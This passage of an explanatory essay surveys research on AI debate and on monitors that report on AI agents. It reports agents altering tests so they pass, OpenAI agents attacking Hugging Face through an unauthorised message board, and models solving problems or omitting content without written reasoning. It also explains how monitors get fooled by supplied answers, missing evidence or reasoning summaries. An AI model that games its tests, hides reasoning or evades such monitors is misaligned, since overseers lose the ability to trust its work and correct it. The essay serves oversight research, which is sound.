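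Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of late 2023. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 versions and another model picked the most persuasive. The results were similar:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Hidden evidence was again the main problem in consultancy, where it contributed to 74% of people's errors. A judge could ask a consultant for evidence against its answer, but an honest consultant with none to show and a dishonest one hiding it would give similar replies. In debates, the most common problem was the honest side's poor choice of quotes, which contributed to 67% of errors. This problem is less worrying, because more capable debaters should choose better quotes. Consistent with this, judges became more accurate as debaters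 became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, extended the comparison to a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate's advantage over the judge answering alone was clearest where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, the results were mixed. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, GPT-4 did worse on nine of ten standard tests as the judge of a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

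### Quotes without the arguments

In these experiments, judges read quotes and arguments together, so the main results don't show which of the two helped. An appendix to Khan and colleagues' paper reports a test that separates them. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates and consultancies in which the AI experts could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because experts defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotes alone, and adding arguments made it much less accurate, so the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

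This is the most direct support for evidence-only reports in debate research. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read, so the 76% in the table comes from a format that their AI judge handled less well. Still, the test used one judge model, which is now old, and questions about stories. A line of code may need an explanation that a line of dialogue often doesn't.

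People seem to rely on quotes too. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% said they mostly used quotes to decide. An earlier paper, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), measured the effect on people's accuracy. In its experiment, 14 hired writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, each supplying a short argument and up to three quotes. Then 194 other people, who could see the whole story, had 90 seconds to choose an answer.

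Accuracy varied a little with how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, but the three conditions always ranked in the same order. People scored 63–70% with the story alone, 68–72% when they also had both sides' quotes and arguments, and 72–74% when they had the quotes without the arguments. The difference between the last two is small, and Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

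Half of the quotes came from writers trying to support a wrong answer, and writers earned a bonus five times as large for each judge who chose a wrong answer as for each who chose a right one. The DeepMind fact-checking study had left open what happens when someone selects true quotes to mislead. Here, people did better with a mix of misleading and honest quotes than with no quotes. This may be partly because they could click on a quote to read the text around it in the story. An overseer who receives quotes from a log should also be able to read the surrounding text.

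Each extra quote also made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, or about 4 points if they saw arguments too. If two monitors report on opposite sides of a case, a company should probably allow each the same number of quotes.

### When the judge already has the evidence

Unlike these judges, overseers of coding agents often have the code and the log but lack the time or skill to see what is wrong. Quoting the code to them may not help much.

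Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this situation in *When does debate help a weak judge?* They gave an AI judge a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer. In debate, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic. It examined the answer, decided for itself whether to agree, and gave its reasons. The researchers could check every answer automatically, so they knew when the judge was right.

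They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every answer therefore gets a poor score even if most answers are correct. They also recorded how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
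|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges a lot and made almost no difference to the other two. It helped mainly by leading judges to reject wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, and accepting wrong answers is the kind of mistake that matters most to an overseer.

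Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successful and unsuccessful pairs. In the successful pairs, the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had little advantage, even though every critic was better at checking answers than at producing them. The successful judges also treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The judge in the gpt-oss pair mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and instead summarised what the critic said and decided whether to believe it. Its rate of checking fell even further, to 16%, when it saw only the critic's opening statement.

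One success involved a problem about trees, which in computing are branching diagrams made of points called nodes. A program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*. It has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of the node itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which one node at the top connects directly to all the others. The top node's subtree has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of size 1, so the total is

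*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1

The proposed program ruled out only totals smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's sample cases, found that the program handled them, and accepted it. The judge had drawn up a table of checks, but none tested the mistaken assumption.

The critic pointed out the 2*n* − 1 minimum and gave a case that the program would get wrong. With *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, no tree exists, because the smallest possible total is 5. But the program wouldn't rule this case out, because 3 isn't smaller than 3. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the program on those numbers and changed its verdict. The critic had reduced a question that was too hard for the judge to a smaller one that the judge could answer.

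Quoting the program couldn't have done this, since the judge already had it. The judge needed someone to explain where to look and what should happen there, which takes reasoning. The strictest version of the proposal would have removed the most useful part of the critic's message.

In one of the failures, the critic was just as helpful. It pointed out that the program's formula, which was right for every *n* from 1 upwards, was wrong for *n* = 0. The judge made a table with a row for *n* = 0 and wrote in it that the program treated this as a special case. The program had no such special case and would have skipped its loop and printed 4. The judge rejected the correct objection with high confidence.

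The false statement was the judge's own, so verifying the critic's statements wouldn't have prevented this mistake. A company could require an AI overseer to quote the lines it relies on, and use software to confirm that those lines exist. In this case, the software would have searched for a line handling *n* = 0 and found none. The software could also have run the program with *n* = 0, which would have been a better check.

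The successes may depend on details of the experiment, which used only five pairs of models. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank, though it remained significant, when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the original ones had made the judge perform unusually badly in consultancy. Objections are also easy to state as small tests in code and logic puzzles, but this may be harder for a research plan or a claim about an agent's intentions.

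### When a few fact-checks make judges worse

In a small 2026 experiment, letting judges check claims made them less accurate. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, debated 106 questions about invented worlds whose descriptions the judge couldn't read. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. After reading a debate, the judge could query a fact-checker, which returned "yes", "no" or "not addressed" depending on whether the description of the world supported a particular statement.

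| Fact-checks allowed | Larger judge chose the wrong side | Smaller judge chose the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 fact-checks, which comes from 39. Thirty-nine debates are too few to show that 20 fact-checks are better than none, because a judge with a 1.9% error rate would have a nearly 50% chance of making no mistakes in that many debates.

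The fact-checker, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, caused part of the problem. In one case, the judge had it check whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The fact-checker answered "no", which made an honest debater's largely true statement look like a lie. Errors like this caused about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge was right without fact-checks but wrong with them.

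A judge that is already right 98% of the time should rarely change its mind because of such a fact-checker. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fact-checker contradicts 5% of honest claims and 80% of dishonest ones. A contradiction is then 16 times as likely for a dishonest claim as for an honest one. The judge starts with odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the side it believes. If the fact-checker contradicts that side, the odds are still about 3 to 1 in its favour, so a judge that switches sides is giving the check too much weight.

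Verified quotes avoid most of this problem because software compares the words without interpreting them. They don't avoid the other problem, which accounted for about 80% of such cases with the smaller judge. The judge would pick a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learn that it was true, and conclude that the dishonest debater was right. An overseer could make the same mistake when a monitor accurately quotes "all tests pass".

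The larger judge's low error rate without checks is hard to interpret, because the reported results don't include how often judges chose correctly without reading a debate. The wrong answers may have been easy to spot. But the two failures could happen in many settings, and they suggest that an overseer with time for only one or two checks should use them on claims that would settle the case.

### How much rebuttals contribute

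Judges seem to gain little from debaters' replies to each other. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's first message, the three judges that had benefited from debate did equally well and gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and further rounds made the weakest judge clearly worse. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments to their earlier experiment and found that people performed about equally well with and without the arguments.

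Opposition can still be useful despite these results. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic had read the proposed answer before it spoke, so its first message was already a rebuttal. The speeches that made no difference were the replies to that rebuttal. Some evidence also favours letting the other side respond. In the debates between people, about a quarter of the judges' errors came when they stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other. An opponent may need only one reply to each report to catch most of what it can.

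Rebuttals might help more during training, because a debater that expects an opponent to expose its lies has a reason not to tell them. If it learns not to lie, rebuttals could have helped even if none appears in the final debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives some support to this idea, since models trained to debate against copies of themselves became more useful to the judge. But that result concerns training to win debates as a whole, and doesn't show that rebuttals caused the improvement.

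### Requiring claims that someone can check

The experiments with stories favour quotes without arguments, while those with code show that a good argument can be what the judge most needs. This is probably because a judge who hasn't read a story lacks evidence, which a well-chosen quote supplies, whereas a judge who has the code but can't see the fault lacks a line of reasoning.

A rule that allows arguments but requires a way to check each claim would suit both. Irving and colleagues' prototype of another game, for people, shows how this can work. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and may say whatever they like to a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel. In their example, Alice says truthfully that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green just above or below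 that spot. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

Irving and colleagues played this game only informally, but found lying extremely difficult. One pixel is enough because debaters seldom have to reveal one. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel to prove her wrong, he in effect admits that she is right.

Under this rule, a debater could claim that the new line in the altered test accepts 39 or that the original test still fails, because anyone can run both tests. The debater could not claim that "the agent was cutting corners" without saying what in the log would show this. Software could reject statements that don't identify a line, an input or an expected result, but it couldn't easily tell whether the check was relevant. The debater should therefore also have to say what the result would prove, which would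 give the judge some protection against true but irrelevant claims.

The rule would exclude some correct arguments. In Khan and colleagues' debates, 26% of the judges' errors were on questions where the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and 14% were on questions where it required a large inference from the text. In such cases, an honest debater might have no argument that passes the rule. If the judge treats the debater's silence as an admission, a stricter rule could make the result worse.

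The rule also wouldn't deal with obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* cites work by Barnes and Christiano from 2020, in which dishonest debaters built arguments so long and complicated that the honest side couldn't give a short, simple reply. A judge may be able to check any step of such an argument, but if nearly all the steps are true, a judge with time for three checks will probably find nothing wrong. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, where a few passages often settled the question. The problem seems more likely in an argument about thousands of lines of code.

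None of these experiments compared ordinary debates with debates under such a rule. Researchers could start by taking existing transcripts, deleting every sentence that offers nothing to check, and asking new judges to decide from either the full or the shortened version. If judges make fewer mistakes with the shortened version, the deleted sentences were leading them to wrong decisions. If they make more, researchers could restore the sentences a few at a time to find out which ones the judges needed.

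## Monitors that report on what AI agents did

A debate judge is given the question to decide at the start, but a monitor has to find it in a log that may contain thousands of routine steps. The monitor does five jobs between reading the log and reporting to the overseer. Following the altered test through all five makes them easier to tell apart.

| Job | What the monitor does with the altered test | How it can mislead an overseer |
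|---|---|---|
| Select | Picks out the changed line and the final message | Leaves out the message that called 40 a typing error |
| Describe | Writes that the new line accepts any number except zero | Writes "tampered with" instead of "changed" |
| Infer | Concludes that the agent weakened the test to make it pass | Assumes without saying so that 40 was the right total |
| Score | Gives the run 8 out of 10 for cheating | Turns several doubtful inferences into one number |
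| Escalate | Sends the run to a person | Leaves another run unread because it scored 3 |

Often one model does all five jobs in a single pass, and the overseer receives a paragraph and a score. But a company can separate the jobs at several points. For example, one model can quote passages from the log, and a second can score them without seeing the rest. This split has improved detection in tests of monitors that look for sabotage, but the second model can't notice what the first left out.

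Software can check the quotations before anyone interprets them. The company can also choose the score at which a run goes to a person, because the right score depends on how bad a missed case would be, and the monitor may not have that information. The company can then remove the score before the person sees the run.

That last step isn't always possible. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards as well as human review. A safeguard that has to stop an agent within seconds must act on the monitor's verdict before a person has read anything.

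### A tool that cites its transcripts

Petri, an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave, produces reports with built-in citations. According to Anthropic, one model puts a target model through an invented scenario, and another scores the transcript. The scoring model, called a judge in Petri, does the job of a monitor. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has since moved the tool's development outside the company, to Meridian Labs.

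Every message in a Petri transcript has a label, such as M3. Meridian Labs' user guide, *Interpreting Results*, explains that the judge model scores the target from 1 to 10 on a list of qualities, such as "concerning". For each score above 1, the judge writes a short justification that refers to particular messages. It also writes a summary and a list of highlights, each with its message label. The highlights cover more than is needed to justify the scores, so that someone can follow the test without opening the transcript.

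The technology site HackerNoon reports that the judge model extracts highlights and citations first, then bases its analysis on them. Meridian Labs' guide lists the parts of the report but not the order in which the model writes them. The order probably matters, because a model's earlier words influence its later ones. If it writes the score first, it may then choose citations that fit the score. Asking for citations first prevents this, but the model has read the whole transcript by then and may already favour a conclusion.

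The judge model gives no justification for a score of 1, which is the best score for most of the qualities. If it overlooked an altered test, the report would contain a 1 and nothing for an overseer to check. Asking the model to cite the most suspicious passage it had considered and dismissed would give the overseer a passage to check first.

Users can also have a different model rescore a stored transcript. If the two models cite the same messages but give different scores, their interpretations of the evidence differ. If they cite different messages, the difference is in which evidence they treat as important, and an overseer can settle that by reading a few lines.

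### Recording the features before seeing the answer

Expecting a particular conclusion can affect what people notice as well as how they interpret it. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had used circular reasoning. After finding real similarities to Mayfield's print, they began to see features in the blurred Madrid print that weren't there.

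Some forensic scientists recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. The examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the record later but has to document the change, so that others can see which features the examiner found in the mark alone and which they added after the comparison.

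Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested whether AI monitors have a similar weakness. Three leading models each wrote numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. The researchers used annotations by physicists and AI models to identify the first false step in each flawed solution. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

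The 24 are the most interesting for oversight because their answers don't reveal the problem. The same thing happens outside physics. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that right answers to school mathematics problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems.

Eight AI monitors looked for errors in the solutions, both with and without being given the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues measured each monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed. Guessing would score 50%. The monitors averaged 63.7% without the answer and 79.6% with it.

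When monitors knew the right answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Most of this increase came from comparing answers rather than from better checking of the reasoning. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but false steps, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. The monitors had read a warning that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

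A rule that only compares final answers, without reading any reasoning, does better still. It flags the 83 wrong-answer solutions out of 107 flawed ones, or 77.6%, and passes all 130 sound ones:

(77.6% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 88.8%

Yet it misses all 24. A company that tested its monitors this way could choose the one that is best at checking answers and believe it had chosen the one that is best at reading reasoning.

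Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the monitors that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer had identified the exact false step. In 98 of those cases, the monitor passed the solution when told that its wrong answer was correct.

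The reverse trick led monitors to report errors that didn't exist. When the researchers took 50 sound solutions and told the monitors that a different, wrong answer was correct, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning, although the step was fine. This is close to what happened to Mayfield, and it is worrying for anyone who relies on reports that cite specific passages, because a monitor could cite a real passage for an error it doesn't contain.

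Monitors that were more accurate without the answer weren't safer when given a wrong one. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate without the answer, flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions in that condition and 19% when told that the wrong answers were right. A monitor can reasonably apply less scrutiny when it is told that an answer is certainly correct, but the answer may still be wrong. Of 99 questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a wrong or defective official answer.

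The study also tested a version of sequential unmasking, in which monitors gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the answer and could revise. They identified the first false step 41.8% of the time, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. But seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct objections to the 24 solutions, more often than when the researchers only asked them to reconsider. The first verdict is therefore worth keeping even if the monitor later withdraws it.

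The evidence about the 24 is thin because the argument for the right answer failed in only two of them, and most of the other errors were harmless slips or side remarks. The experiments with false answers are more convincing because the reasoning stayed the same and only the supplied answer changed.

A company could apply the idea to coding logs by withholding the agent's final message until the monitor has listed the files and tests that the agent changed. The monitor would still see some test results early, since they appear throughout a log, but it would have recorded the changes before reading the agent's claim that "all tests pass".

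### Longer reviews and more rejections

In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested how many planned actions a monitor should review at once before an agent carries them out.

They started with correct plans for two kinds of agent, one serving customers of an online shop and one operating several apps. They made a copy of each plan with a single wrong action at the end, such as cancelling another customer's order. Six AI monitors then reviewed the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of the correct and altered plans. The table shows two monitors' results for the shop.

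| Actions reviewed together | Llama 3.3 70B: wrong plans rejected | Llama 3.3 70B: correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: wrong plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

By eight actions, Claude Opus 4.8 was rejecting every plan, correct or wrong, so its verdict carried no information. Counting only the wrong plans would still make longer reviews look safer. Han and colleagues subtracted the rejection rate for correct plans from the rate for wrong ones, and all six monitors scored highest on this measure with one or two actions, in both settings. The exact rates for the shop are uncertain because it had only 31 correct plans, so one rejection changes the rate for correct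 plans by about 3 points.

The monitors' main difficulty was missing observations. Since the agent hadn't yet carried out the actions under review, a monitor might see that the agent planned to look up an order, but not what the order contained. The monitors were instructed never to treat a missing result as evidence of an error. Even so, when Qwen2.5-14B, one of the smaller monitors, rejected correct plans in long reviews, it mostly cited missing or unverifiable evidence.

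Han and colleagues then supplied the results that the earlier actions would have produced. With eight actions, Llama's rejections of correct plans at the shop fell from 94% to 29%. Meaningless filler text did not have this effect, so the content of the results caused the drop. For the agent operating apps, supplying the results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, and the rest is unexplained.

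A monitor that reports after the event can see what each action returned, so it should handle long logs better. It loses this advantage if someone trims the log to a list of commands to save money. The same applies when one model selects passages for another to score. If the first model quotes the command that ran the tests but not their output, the second may treat the missing output as a sign of guilt. An evidence-only report should keep each action together with its result.

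### Success on one task

A monitor that passes one test may fail at a task that sounds similar. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that both included GPT-5.4 as a monitor. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer.

In one study, GPT-5.4 acted as the monitor and had to tell whether a misleading hint had changed another model's answer to a factual question. The hint claimed that an expert supported a wrong option. GPT-5.4 classified all 22 cases correctly. However, a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well, because every changed answer matched the hint and every unchanged answer was correct. The sample was also small enough that a monitor with 87% accuracy would get all 22 cases right about once in 20 attempts.

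In the other study, a jury of GPT-5.4 and two other OpenAI models judged analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury had the code and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It was right about 42% of one model's analyses, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have been right for 53%. The gap may be due to chance, but the jury also fell below this baseline on analyses by two other models. Across all three sets of analyses, it recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

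One analysis that fooled the jury was coherent but wrong. It claimed that hidden end-of-text characters would make a program reserve too little memory, because one function would stop counting at such a character while others kept copying past it. In fact, all the functions stop at the same character. Human experts rejected the analysis, and the jury had all the information it needed to do the same.

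Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions that required the jury to quote code as evidence for each condition a flaw required. With these instructions, the jury went from accepting too many analyses to labelling almost none correct. Companies that introduce citation rules should therefore retest their monitors on both good and bad cases.

The researchers propose attaching a "licensing statement" to every claim that a monitor works. The statement would specify what the monitor is supposed to detect and what material it was given, and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. The 22 correct answers would justify using GPT-5.4 to flag answers swayed by similar hints, but not claiming that it can judge security analyses or that the other model's written reasoning shows how that model reached its answer.

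Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors but think separate evidence will still be needed. Once a monitor may be better than the people checking it, its agreement with their labels is only weak evidence of its accuracy. To check a claimed security flaw, for example, someone could run the proposed attack and see whether it works.

### A thousand hours of reading

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and a person needs six minutes to read each log. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours, a full day's work for 125 people. If a monitor flags 1% of the runs and people read only those, they read 100 logs, which takes 10 hours.

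Reading an evidence-only report for every run would take too long. Even if a person could assess the few quotations in each report in 30 seconds, 10,000 reports would take 83 hours. So the company may need a verdict to choose which runs people read, even if the readers never see it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who describes companies where hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception", which requires some way to identify the exceptions.

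When misconduct is rare, reviewers find it much faster by reading flagged runs than by reading random ones. If agents cheat in 20 of 10,000 runs, and the 100 flagged runs include 16 of those 20, a reviewer can find 16 cases in 10 hours by reading the flagged runs. A reviewer who reads random runs at the same speed will find about one case every 50 hours.

But if overseers know that they only see suspicious runs, they can infer the monitor's verdict even when its score is hidden. The company could mix the 100 flagged runs with 100 that the monitor passed, without labelling them, and tell the overseers that the pile contains both kinds. The reading would take 20 hours instead of 10, but the overseers would have to judge each run on its evidence.

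Reading the extra runs also checks what the monitor misses, but slowly. With 4 cheating runs among the 9,900 that the monitor passed, reading 100 random runs a day would turn up one about every 25 days. Reading random runs is a good way to expose a monitor that misses a common kind of cheating, but a company could wait months to learn that its monitor misses a rare kind.

Limited reading time also means that an unflagged run may still deserve attention. A company with 10 hours available for reading may send people the 100 highest-scoring runs on a day when 300 deserve attention, leaving the other 200 uncleared. Similarly, in its work on cheating, AISI treats the number of cases its monitor detected as a minimum because the monitor may have missed some. Strictly, the number is a minimum only if false alarms are rare, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

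### Counts and motives in METR's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing tests hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was investigated by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report contains both counts and an explanation of the agents' motives, and readers should treat the two differently.

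The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages. Both counts are observations because anyone with the board's records could repeat them.

METR's figure of about 700 agents that took part in the attack is also a count, but it depends on what counts as taking part. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were "spoofed", which also depends on a definition. A precise percentage can look like pure observation even when someone had to judge each case. Readers can check such a figure if they have the definition and a sample of the cases.

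According to noze's summary of METR's account, the agents' main motive was to understand how the software that scored their test worked. This is an inference, however strongly the agents' own words support it. One way to test it would be to tell the agents exactly how the scoring worked, run them again, and see whether their behaviour changed. The investigators couldn't do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

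Before the investigation began, OpenAI had also limited its scope to July 7–13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. Even if the counts are exactly right for that week, they may be a poor guide to the weeks around it. When the organisation under investigation sets the scope, the report should state that scope beside the totals, as Greenblatt does.

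The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, using about $400,000 worth of tokens at list prices. One of these models had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had understated it on purpose.

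The investigators could correct the description because they could check the transcript. An overseer who received only the first analyst's account would have had no reason to do so. If the analyst had had to quote the relevant passage beside its description, anyone who read both might have noticed the mismatch.

### Less reasoning to quote

Most of what monitors can report about an agent's intentions comes from its written reasoning, and models are becoming less reliant on writing their reasoning down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

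AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase means that a model can now do substantial thinking without writing anything a monitor could quote.

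Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its researchers found that models which predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Later training by trial and reward can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers describe measures of these two abilities as imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability.

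Monitors often read less than the model wrote. Li and colleagues point out that some AI companies release a summary in place of the original reasoning. The summary may remove hesitation and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A monitor that quotes such a summary is quoting another system's description of the reasoning, even if software confirms that the quotation is exact.

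These changes do little to hide an altered line of code, which the monitor can still quote, but they reduce what an overseer can learn from a lack of suspicious reasoning. Suppose 5% of agents cheat, and 80% of those write down their intention while honest agents never write anything similar. If the monitor finds no such statement, the probability of cheating falls from 5% to about 1%. If only 20% of cheating agents write it down, the probability falls only to about 4%. A monitor that reports "no sign of intent to deceive" should therefore also report how much of the agent's reasoning it could read, and whether it read the original or a summary.
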